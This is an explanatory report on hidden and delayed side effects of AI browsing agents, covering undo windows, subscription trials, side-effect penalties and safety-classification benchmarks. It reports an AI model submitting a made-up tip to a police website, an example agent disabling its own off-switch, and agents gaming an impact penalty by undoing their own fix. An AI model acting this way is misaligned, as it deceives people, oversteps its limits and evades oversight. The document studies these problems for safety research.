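The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. For a service, the 14 days start when the customer makes the contract. In the *Sofatutor* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a free trial turns into a paid subscription and the seller clearly stated the later price, the customer can withdraw only once, at the start of the trial. For a 30-day trial, the right ends on day 14, more than two weeks before anyone could notice the first fee. Since June 2026, EU law has also required sellers to provide an online withdrawal function, which makes withdrawing faster but doesn't extend the deadline.

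British consumers also have 14 days to cancel most online contracts. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 adds duties for subscriptions, including reminders before a trial becomes a paid contract and a new 14-day cooling-off period once it does. Parliament left the start date to ministers. These protections would be much more useful for an agent-started trial than the EU's single right, because both the reminder and the second cooling-off period come when payment is due.

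A reminder works only if the user reads it. Einav and colleagues simulated a stronger rule that ends a subscription unless the subscriber renews it every six months. The rule removed 45% of the excess revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the other model. The simulation held prices and the number of new subscribers fixed, though a real rule might change both.

### When a possible undo comes too late

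An undo is useful only if someone starts it in time and can finish it. In practice, the user can reverse a side effect only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{respond}} \le t_{\text{undo}}$$

where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the detection delay, $t_{\text{respond}}$ is the time the user then needs to act, and $t_{\text{undo}}$ is the length of the undo window. All three have to use the same starting point. If a refund closes 14 days after a charge and the charge comes on day 30, the window for that refund closes on day 44 after the agent's action.

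Response time can matter as much as detection delay. A user who notices the membership fee on day 42 but takes three days to recover the password for the shop account can't act until day 45 and gets nothing back.

Someone who relies on the consequence to alert them can't notice the side effect before the consequence surfaces, so their detection delay is at least the latency. If the latency exceeds the undo window, they will always be too late. The EU withdrawal right for a 30-day trial is one example, although anyone who opened the membership page in the first two weeks could have used it.

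The windows that people rely on differ enormously:

| Way of undoing the action | Length of the window | When the window opens |
|---|---|---|
| Unsending an email in Gmail | 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's setting | When the user or agent presses Send |
| Unsending a message in Apple's Messages app | 2 minutes | When the message goes out |
| Restoring a storage volume deleted at Railway | 48 hours | At the deletion |
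| Withdrawing from an online purchase of goods in the EU | 14 days, with exceptions | At delivery |
| Withdrawing from an online service contract in the EU | 14 days, with exceptions | When the customer makes the contract |
| Restoring a file from the trash in Google Drive | 30 days | When the file goes into the trash |
| Reclaiming an authorised direct debit in the euro payment system | 8 weeks | On the day of the debit |
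| Disputing a billing error on a US credit card | 60 days | When the card company sends the first statement with the error |

Gmail's undo works by holding a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. That is long enough for someone who spots a wrong name just after pressing Send, but it almost never helps someone whose agent sent the email while they were away.

The start of the window for undoing a side effect matters as much as its length. The window for recovering a deleted file opens at deletion, even if no one notices. The window for disputing a card charge opens only when the charge appears on a statement, so a long trial doesn't shorten it. A cardholder has a much better chance of disputing the charge in time if a 60-day window starts with the statement than if it starts when the agent signs up.

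A purchase may also not qualify for reversal, even before the deadline. The US right to dispute a card charge covers billing errors, such as charges the cardholder did not authorise, but a shop could reply that the customer's own agent accepted the membership. An EU customer may be unable to withdraw from an online purchase of goods made to order, however quickly they notice. A reviewer who knows only that "returns are possible for 14 days" therefore can't tell whether a particular purchase can be returned.

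### The grinder's membership trial, day by day

Suppose the trial starts on day 0, the shop charges $15 on day 30 and every 30 days after that, and refunds close 14 days after each charge. By day $t$, the user has paid

$$15 \times \left\lfloor \frac{t}{30} \right\rfloor$$

dollars, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of charges. The table assumes that the user cancels and asks for a refund on the day they notice:

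| Day the user notices | Charged so far | Still refundable | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 35 | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| 45 | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| 65 | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| 365 | $180 | $15 | $165 |

On day 45, the first charge is one day too late to refund. After a year, the user has paid 12 membership charges, totaling $180. The user can still get a refund for the twelfth, which came on day 360, but not for the other 11.

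Cancelling the membership stops further charges at any stage, but it doesn't refund earlier ones. On day 365 the user can still cancel easily but can't recover most of the money already paid.

The attention rates in *Selling Subscriptions* give a rough idea of how often a user might overlook a subscription charge for a year. Suppose the user notices each monthly charge with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others, and cancels as soon as they notice one. On average, they pay $1/\lambda$ charges, including the one they notice, and the chance that they miss all 12 charges in the first year is $(1-\lambda)^{12}$.

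| Attention rate | Average number of charges | Average total at $15 each | Chance of missing 12 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.502 (service G, the highest) | 2.0 | $30 | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.18 (average) | 5.6 | $83 | 9% |
| 0.045 (service I, the lowest) | 22.2 | $333 | 58% |

This stretches the study beyond its purpose, since $\lambda$ measures how often people reconsider a subscription they chose, which is not quite the same as spotting a charge they don't recognise. Attention also probably varies, and someone who never reads card statements will miss the twelfth charge for the same reason as the first. Even so, the calculation suggests that a full year of unwanted charges is plausible for a minority of users at average attention.

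### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An effect can be visible within a second and still go unnoticed for months. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

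The timeline in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) separates the delays clearly:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip at 11:27 p.m. | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |

The latency was practically zero, because the police website received the tip as soon as the model submitted it. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the incident, and another nine passed before the police knew. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Seventy-two days is longer than nearly every window for undoing an action in the table above. Only the card dispute window might still be open, because it starts with the statement.

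The police had the submission all along but didn't know to look for it. After Anthropic contacted them, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to homicide investigators. It could therefore still be undone on day 81, since the police could disregard a tip that no investigator had acted on, but this was not because of any Anthropic safeguard. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, and a more convincing one might have reached investigators. An investigator could then have spent days on it, or visited someone who happened to match a description. A retraction in October would not have recovered that time or undone the visit.

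The model's instructions help explain how this happened. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by ABC News, they forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid it to submit forms, which might only send a question about opening hours on a shop's website but can start an investigation on a police website.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four categories of behaviour. The company found that the cases it had identified in these categories had minimal real-world impact. This does not contradict the police department's complaint, which was about how long the tip went undiscovered and the safeguards that should have prevented it. The low level of damage after 81 days undiscovered is little evidence of how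 much harm the next case will do.

### Predicting delayed effects by comparing futures

A check that waits for consequences will miss short undo windows, so it would help if an agent could predict consequences before it acts. AI researchers worked on this problem before language models could operate websites. Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for side effects from that reward:

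$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight given to that distance.

Simply counting differences would penalise harmless changes, while penalising only whether the agent can return to the baseline has a different fault. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both make the return impossible, so both get the maximum penalty. Relative reachability avoids this by asking how many states the agent has put out of reach:

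$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(s; x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula averages, over all states, any loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Each broken vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage.

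Detecting delayed effects takes a further step, because a direct comparison of states can miss them. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will break when it reaches the end. Krakovna and colleagues compare the present state with a baseline in which the agent skipped only its latest action. Immediately after the agent puts the vase down, it is intact in both states. By the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the vase on the belt, so it breaks there too and the comparison shows no difference.

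The solution is to simulate two futures as soon as the agent has acted:

1. Start one simulation from the actual state, with the vase on the belt.
2. Start the other from the baseline, with the vase where it was before.
3. Let the agent do nothing in either simulation.
4. Compare what is reachable at every future step.

The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent gets a penalty for putting it on the belt before anything has broken. These simulations are called inaction rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues combine all the future steps into one value for each state $x$:

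$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}; x)$$

Here, $s_{t+k}$ is the simulated state $k$ steps ahead, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The penalty compares these values for the two futures.

$\gamma$ determines how much a late effect counts. A permanent loss that begins $K$ steps ahead gets $\gamma^K$ times the penalty it would get if it began immediately. With one step per day and $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss that starts on day 30 gets 74% of the immediate penalty, and one that starts after a year gets about 3%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the day-30 loss gets only 4%, so the penalty would barely discourage an agent from starting a month-long trial.

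Other methods use a fixed horizon, which has a sharper cut-off. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that the simulated period must be long enough and that any effect after it goes undetected. A four-week simulation would end two days before the grinder's first membership fee.

Looking only one step ahead can also make a serious delayed effect seem small. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the example of an agent that can disable its own off-switch. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so comparing disabling the switch with waiting one step gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing it with being shut down would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The paper suggests simulating further ahead to capture the difference.

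### Where the simulated future fails

Even a perfect simulation can give an agent the wrong incentive. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the door of a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then, whether or not it plans to close the door behind it. Once the door is open, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason left to close the door.

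A subscription has the same structure. If an agent has to start a trial to complete its task, a comparison with its latest action penalises it once, when the trial starts. After that, renewal is the default, so the agent gains nothing by cancelling before day 30.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the present with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start of the task. In that world the door stays closed and the vase survives, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But they had found a drawback to this baseline in earlier experiments. In one, the agent had to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. With some versions of the penalty, the agent did so, collected its reward, and put the vase back. The vase breaks in the world where the agent does nothing, so letting it break brought the actual world closer to the baseline. Similarly, an agent asked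 to cancel a membership might cancel it and then sign up again.

Doing nothing is also often a poor default to measure side effects against. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driver on a winding road, who would crash by doing nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes the opposite problem. A simulation that assumes the agent never acts again will predict that a jumping agent falls, even if the agent would really have controlled its landing. In the grinder order, such a simulation would count a year of membership fees against the agent even if its next action was to cancel the trial. The paper recommends simulating what the agent would really do next, which requires predicting both the agent and its surroundings well.

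The greatest obstacle for browsing agents is the simulator. In the 2018 experiments, agents moved around small grids, and the researchers used a perfect model of what would happen if an agent did nothing and calculated reachability between all pairs of states. They acknowledge that this exact version isn't practical for anything more complex. A simulator for the grinder order would have to reproduce the shop's billing system, the marketing company's mailing schedule and the behaviour of both Danas.

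A language model can predict some of this from ordinary knowledge. Scheduled effects hardly require prediction, because the agent can often read about them before it acts. For example, the checkout page may state that the membership renews on day 30 for $15. Triggered effects are much less predictable. The agent can't learn from any page whether someone will steal the saved card number from the shop, or in which year.

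## Can people or models assign the classes correctly?

A classification helps a reviewer only if the people or models applying it usually pick the right class. There is mixed evidence that they can do this for reversibility, and almost no evidence for visibility and latency. Annotators who agree about what an action does can still disagree about how much it matters. Models classify ordinary steps well but do poorly when the right class depends on something other than the action itself.

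A useful starting point is a dataset of real websites. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, had trained annotators label 4,939 possible actions on 193 sites. Each annotator spent up to an hour on a site looking for actions that change something, and gave each action one of three levels:

| Level | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Trivial effects that the user can undo at once | Typing a review without submitting it, following a link |
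| Low | Minor, reversible effects on the individual user only | Logging out, adding an item to a cart |
| High | Significant or irreversible effects, which may reach others or carry legal, financial or ethical risks | Posting a review, sending an email, deleting an account |

Annotators carried out an action only if they couldn't judge its risk otherwise, and they could change the label after seeing the result. Three reviewers then checked the labels, but the paper gives no figure for how often people agreed. Actions the annotators left unmarked counted as safe, so a click with an effect that nobody noticed could have entered the data as safe, which is a problem for studying hidden side effects.

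Zheng and colleagues showed models a page and a proposed action and asked for the action's risk level. They report that the frontier models of the time were less than 60% accurate and, except for GPT-4o-mini, recognised less than 60% of the high-risk actions. In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini recognised 64% to 80% of high-risk actions, depending on the test set, but only 7% to 22% of low-risk ones, probably because it labelled so many actions high-risk. Extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more accurate overall, but in most comparisons it also made the model recognise fewer high-risk actions.

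Further training on the dataset helped far more, raising the accuracy of a small model with 7 billion parameters from 37% to 80% and its recall of high-risk actions from 20% to 76%. Recall was only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, compared with 83% to 90% on the other three test sets. A user could expect this model to miss about one in three high-risk actions on an unfamiliar kind of site.

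Some errors came from judging a step by its wording or the task around it. One model rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although the button only opened the next page. During a passport application, a model rated ticking an acknowledgement box as low-risk. It should have rated the step as safe, because nothing happens until the applicant submits the form.

### Results with newer models

Nobody appears to have published WebGuard results for the models of late 2026, but other tests give some idea of the progress since. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, used 324 proposed desktop actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. The models date from late 2025:

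| Model | Accuracy on all 324 actions | On 49 steps from ordinary runs | On 58 actions from runs with an added hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 100% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.3% | 87.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 73.5% | 43.1% |

The last column matters most for side effects. In one of these tasks, a user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the researchers have added entries from other websites that should stay. Clearing the whole browser history would delete those too, so whether a click on "Delete" is safe depends on what else is in the list. The column has only 58 actions, so the differences between the models could easily be due to chance, but all three did much worse on these actions than on ordinary steps.

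Correct labels also don't guarantee that an agent will act safely. When Gemini checked each action of an agent working on 45 tasks with an added hazard, the number of tasks the agent completed unsafely fell only from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%).

A model may also detect that a run was risky without identifying the risky step, which a reviewer needs to know to undo something. In *HINTBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at detecting risky runs, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. It scored 46 at locating the risky step with broad risk categories and 36 with fine ones.

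The best results came from current models that could read the tools' source code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon independently decide whether each of 366 tools was destructive, meaning that it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The two models agreed on 89% of the tools. Two people then labelled a sample of 60 without seeing the models' answers and settled each label by discussion. They felt sure about 56 of their labels, and 51 of those matched the models' final labels. In the other five cases, the models labelled a tool destructive but the people considered its action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

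That is a respectable result for a yes-or-no question, but a browsing agent never sees a shop's source code and must infer from the page what a button does.

### What the Apple study could and could not test

Zhang and colleagues asked about reversibility separately, using the categories of their taxonomy for phone interfaces. They had 15 people record 250 short sequences of phone screens, each showing an action that the person would not want an AI agent to take unasked. Sixteen annotators then labelled the recordings, with two people on each and a third to settle any disagreement. After the annotators removed incomplete recordings, 209 remained.

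The annotators also rated each action's overall impact as minimal if an agent could act without asking, moderate if they would want to confirm first, and significant if they would rather do it themselves. The best of five models, a version of GPT-4 that could see the screenshots, matched their rating 58.4% of the time. That is only 9.1 percentage points better than always answering "moderate", the rating the annotators gave 49.3% of the recordings.

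For the separate categories, the researchers added samples from two older collections of phone recordings. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the combinations of model and prompt that produced usable answers:

| Category | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| User's intent | 25.3% | 63.3% |
| Impact on the interface | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Impact on the user | 22.6% | 49.1% |
| Impact on other people | 23.9% | 86.9% |
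| Reversibility | 46.6% | 67.1% |
| Effects left by a rollback | 84.2% | 98.3% |
| Effect of repeating the action | 61.4% | 95.8% |
| Dependence on outside conditions | 35.1% | 94.2% |

The high figures warrant some caution because about 85% of these recordings came from the older collections, which consist mostly of browsing and searching. A model that gave the same answer nearly every time could have done well on rollback effects, since there is usually nothing to roll back. Reversibility remained difficult even with so many harmless recordings. The models are also old, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would score.

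Zhang and colleagues didn't test models on execution verification or impact scope, the two categories in their taxonomy closest to visibility and latency. Nearly all the recorded actions had an immediate effect that the user could confirm on the screen, so there were too few contrasting cases to test. This was because they had asked people to produce actions with an impact during a session on a borrowed virtual phone, a format that doesn't suit delayed effects such as a trial that renews a month later. The study therefore can't show whether a model would recognise a hidden or delayed effect. WebGuard and OSGuard can't show this either, because neither has a label for how visible an effect is or when it surfaces.

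These tests also fit side effects poorly because they give one label to a whole action or recording, while a single click can have several effects. In the coffee-grinder order, clicking "Place order" bought the grinder, subscribed the user to a newsletter and saved the card. A model could correctly rate that click as high-risk because of the purchase and still miss the other two effects.

### Labels that combine several properties

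WebGuard's top level, high-risk, covers actions whose consequences are significant *or* irreversible. It includes a trivial email that can't be unsent, such as one telling the wrong person what a grinder cost, as well as an expensive flight booking with free cancellation. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the label whether an action has to be checked before it happens or whether the check could wait until later.

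The impact levels in the Apple study combine even more considerations, because they record how much control the annotator wanted, whatever the reason. Some people agreed on an action's categories but disagreed on whether its impact was moderate or significant. One person may mind a public post more than another does, so the disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake by either.

OSGuard's "unsafe" label combines severity and authorisation, covering consequential effects beyond what the task requires. The same deletion is therefore allowed if the user requested it and unsafe otherwise. The label helps identify side effects but doesn't indicate how urgently to undo them.

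Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, object to labels that merge a perceived risk, an actual violation and the decision to step in. If the training data marks opening a banking app as unsafe because a wrongful transfer came later, a model trained on it learns to block harmless tasks that also begin by opening the app. *MobileGrail* uses two separate labels. "Unsafe" applies only to the action that commits the violation, while "block" can apply earlier, from the first action that the user's request no longer explains. If an agent selects the wrong recipient for a transfer, a checker may block the agent then, but must do so by the time the agent confirms the payment.

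Merged labels are reasonable for a system that only has to choose between asking the user and continuing. They are poor evidence of whether a model can judge the three properties, because it can get the merged label right for the wrong reason.

### Two comparisons for the Reversibility Classes

The five Reversibility Classes keep severity out of the label, which should make them easier to check. For the first comparison, the two authors, Waghmare and Sufi, drew 150 tools from their registry. Sufi was the only reviewer and rated 148 of them, leaving out two payment tools for lack of evidence about how they work. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's draft labels for 75 tools, were higher (meaning a harder recovery) for 67, and were lower for six.

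| Draft label | Tools rated | Same rating | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | Not possible |
| Restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| Irreversible | 34 | 30 | Not possible | 4 |

The two sets of labels matched for 58 of the 68 tools at the two ends of the scale, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. Only one of the 31 restorable tools kept its label. The review therefore largely supports the distinction between tools that change nothing and tools whose effects nobody can undo. It gives much less support to the middle classes, which are the main advantage over a simple split.

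The overall match of 51% does not measure accuracy, because there were no known correct answers. An AI system helped draft the registry and also proposed most of the review ratings. For 139 of the 148 tools, Sufi approved those proposals in batches. At least one proposal was wrong. It put a browser search tool in the "no effect" class, although the tool has an option that writes the results to a file.

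The figure also depends on the sample, which included every restorable and compensable tool in the registry. Weighting each row of the table by its class's share of the registry raises the match to about 74%. The weighted figure describes the whole registry more fairly, but it still only compares one set of draft judgments with another.

The second comparison used the marks that developers attach to their own tools, such as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into classes for the 481 tools whose marks they could verify. The converted class differed from the registry label for 118 tools (24.5%). It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Ten tools labelled irreversible in the registry were marked read-only, and 22 tools labelled as having no effect were classed as irreversible from their marks.

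If an agent asked the user about any tool classed as compensable or worse, 61 of the 118 differences would change whether it asks. It would ask about 41 tools only if it relied on the marks, and about 20 only if it relied on the registry. Nobody has established which source is right in each case. Thirteen of the 118 differences arise only because the marks can't express the compensable class.

### Why raters disagree

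People can agree closely about an agent's actions when the question is narrow. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), three annotators decided whether each action fitted the user's task and, if not, which of three kinds of misalignment it showed. Their agreement was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could find everything they needed in the request and the recording, but reversibility also depends on who else saw the change, who is trying to undo it and what the surrounding system has kept.

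Raters disagree partly over whether notifications count. Waghmare and Sufi's rules exclude incidental ones, such as the emails a ticket system sends when an agent changes a ticket's status. A rater who counts those emails will choose a higher class, which may explain part of the upward shift among restorable tools.

Raters can also have different people in mind when they judge whether a side effect can be reversed. If an employee's agent deletes a shared folder that only an administrator can bring back, the deletion is restorable for the administrator but hard to recover from for the employee. The tool's name, "delete folder", is the same in both cases, so a label is incomplete unless it specifies the person.

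A tool's name often doesn't include the fact that determines its class. The registry puts closing a browser in the "hard to recover" class, and Sufi's review put it in "irreversible". The browser tests showed that what happens to an unsaved draft depends on the editor and the browser, so one label can't be right in every case.

A description can leave out effects too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares what tools' descriptions disclose with what their code does. A tool has undeclared side effects if

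$$\Psi_{\text{act}} \setminus \Psi_{\text{claim}} \neq \varnothing$$

where $\Psi_{\text{act}}$ is the set of changes that the code makes and $\Psi_{\text{claim}}$ the set that the description discloses. Two careful raters who read only the description would agree with each other about such a tool and both be wrong. High agreement is therefore not proof of a correct label.

On a screen, the same problem arises with buttons whose effect depends on the app. In some apps "Send" transfers the money, and in others it opens a confirmation page. Zhang, Li and Chen call such buttons commit-ambiguous and don't penalise their model for treating one as unsafe. They took their training labels from 32 test applications they built to record the effect of every action. This is probably the most reliable way to produce labels, but it requires access to the app's stored data, which only the company has for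 a real shop.

### Fixed rules, model judgment and unknown actions

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it, but its answers can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of its rules. They had derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but not whether the rules put tools in the right class.

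Rules also need action names that indicate the effect. "Delete file" does, but a browsing agent's actions are mostly clicks, and a rule that sees only "click" can't distinguish "Next" from "Place order". A person or model has to read the page to tell them apart.

A model can assign the classes, but with the errors described above. GPT-4, for instance, rated clearing the history of an empty calculator as having significant impact. A model can also have the relevant fact and fail to use it. *SEAM* (2026) rebuilt the moment before an agent submitted a harmful form and asked the agent whether to submit or stop. Asking lowered the share of harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points. The drop was 17 to 27 points when the key fact was in the website's own records, but no more than about 5 when the agent had read it in an email several steps earlier.

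Developers' marks on tools are a third possible basis for assigning the classes, but they are often uninformative. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools in July 2026. Of these, 65.8% had a mark for whether the tool is destructive. The mark is meaningful only if the tool isn't read-only, which left 12.9%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were marked as destructive.

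A system therefore needs a policy for actions it can't classify. Treating every unrecognised action as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do, is the safer mistake in any single case, but it causes interruptions. Yao and colleagues calculated the effect of such a policy in 25 open-source applications for running agents. By default, 60.7% of the pairings of an application with a destructive tool let the agent call the tool without a person's approval. If the applications asked for approval of every tool not marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, made up of destructive tools wrongly marked as safe.

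The drawback would be many more questions about harmless tools. Among tools that an automatic filter had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairings in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These are shares of pairings, not calls, so they don't measure how often a particular user would be interrupted.

The interruptions matter because irreversible actions are rare. If a share $p$ of calls is irreversible, and a checker flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of all other calls, the proportion of its warnings that are correct is

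$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

Anthropic's sample of real calls suggests that 0.8% of calls are irreversible ($p = 0.008$). If the checker catches 76% of these ($r = 0.76$, taken from the WebGuard model) and wrongly flags an assumed 5% of the other calls ($f = 0.05$), only 11% of its warnings would be correct. Out of 1,000 calls, the user would see about 56 warnings, six of them for irreversible actions, and the checker would miss two other irreversible actions. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, 38% of the warnings would be correct. Treating every unknown call as irreversible raises $f$ by an amount that depends on how many calls are unknown.

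A sensible combination would use rules for tools with a known, narrow function and a model for pages that need interpreting. The model could raise a class on its own judgment, but should lower one only on evidence, such as a backup that the software has confirmed or a cancellation policy on the page. Wrongly lowering a class can lead to the user losing a file, which is worse than the unnecessary question they get when the model wrongly raises one.

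The worst-case default isn't workable for clicks, because an agent that asked before every click would be slower than doing the task by hand. Training a model to recognise the click that commits an action looks more promising. On 210 unsafe phone tasks, mostly in apps not in its training data, the two-billion-parameter version of *MobileGrail* intercepted 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same model without the training. The training also reduced premature interventions from 58.6% to 5.2%, though the trained model still missed nearly a quarter of the violations.

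## How much review does each class deserve, and when?

A check is worth making if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs in time. Let $p$ be the chance that a side effect has occurred (or is about to, if the check comes before the action), and $d$ the chance that the check finds it. If the check finds it, the loss is $L_{\text{now}}$. If not, the loss is $L_{\text{late}}$, which is what the user loses by finding it later or never. Without a check, the expected loss is $p\,L_{\text{late}}$. With a check that costs $c$, the expected total is

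$$c + p\,\big[\,d\,L_{\text{now}} + (1-d)\,L_{\text{late}}\,\big]$$

The check pays if this total is lower than $p\,L_{\text{late}}$, which simplifies to

$$p \times d \times (L_{\text{late}} - L_{\text{now}}) > c$$

Finding an irreversible effect early barely reduces the loss, so $L_{\text{now}}$ is close to $L_{\text{late}}$ and the left side is close to zero. Any useful check has to come before the action. For a hidden effect, $d$ is near zero unless the check covers a place that holds the evidence, however long the user spends on it. For a delayed effect, $L_{\text{late}}$ rises sharply when the undo window closes, so the last useful check must leave enough time to respond before then. Severity also matters because it determines the size of both losses.

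### The grinder order in dollars

Suppose a check takes 30 seconds of a person's time, worth $60 an hour, so $c$ is $0.50. Suppose also that a check in the right place finds the side effect 90% of the time, and that a user who finds it in time loses nothing. The chances and losses below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Side effect | Chance | Loss if missed | Value of a check | Worth $0.50? |
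|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscription | 0.3 | $1 | $0.27 | No |
| Saved card | 0.5 | $5 | $2.25 | Yes |
| Membership trial | 0.1 | $180 | $16.20 | Yes |
| Email to the wrong person, checked before sending | 0.02 | $200 | $3.60 | Yes |
| Email to the wrong person, checked after sending | 0.02 | $200 | About $0 | No |

The $180 figure for the trial is pessimistic because it assumes the user overlooks a full year of fees. With the average loss of $83 calculated earlier from subscribers' attention rates, the check would still be worth about $7.50, or 15 times its cost.

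The $200 figure for the email assumes it contains something private. If the email reveals only the price of a coffee grinder and the harm is $1, the check is worth less than two cents. At these odds, a check is worthwhile only if the email could cause a loss of at least about $28. So although irreversibility determines when to check, not every irreversible action is worth checking.

The newsletter doesn't justify a separate check, but one visit to the shop account can cover several side effects. The user should then add up their values:

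$$\sum_i p_i\, d_i\, (L_{\text{late},i} - L_{\text{now},i}) > c$$

A user who has already opened the account to remove the card might need another five seconds to check the newsletter setting. Those five seconds cost about eight cents, and the check is worth 27 cents.

A second check for the trial can also be worthwhile. If the user looks at the membership page on the evening of the order and finds nothing, there is still a 1.1% chance that a trial exists and the user missed it. Another look shortly before day 30 would be worth about $1.78. This assumes that the two looks are independent, which is optimistic, because someone who misread the page once may misread it again. It might be better to check the card statement within 14 days of the first fee, while the shop in the example still gives refunds.

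### Checks during a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a similar model to decide when an agent should pause during a multi-step task. They watched eight people supervise agents. When the result looked wrong, the participants usually searched the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct the first mistake, and waited for it to redo the rest. Frequent checks take time, but they shorten the search and leave less to redo.

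The model uses the chance that each step is correct to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. In one example, an agent takes five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step always takes the same time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best schedule has checks after the second, third and fifth. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, this kind of scheduling reduced time per task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

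Zhou and colleagues assume that the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. Their schedule of checks minimises time, so it could let an agent send several emails before the next check. The schedule suits restorable work, such as filling a shopping cart or editing an image. A payment or a message needs its own check immediately beforehand, wherever the schedule places the other checks.

### Do agents ask at the right moment?

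A check before an irreversible action usually depends on the agent recognising the action and stopping for confirmation. OpenAI has tested how reliably its agents do this. The first row comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and the others from its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The two reports may have used different tests.

| Agent or model | Asked before payments | Asked before high-stakes messages | Asked before relevant actions in general |
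|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of limitations in the test. ChatGPT agent also asked every time before changing who could access a document. At launch, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation while it was using a logged-in email or bank account.

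These are good results for the actions that matter most, but they don't show how often the agents asked unnecessarily, or whether the question told the user enough to spot a mistake. An agent that asks "Shall I place the order?" passes the test even if it doesn't mention the ticked newsletter box. Confirmation is useful for a hidden side effect only if the agent's question mentions it.

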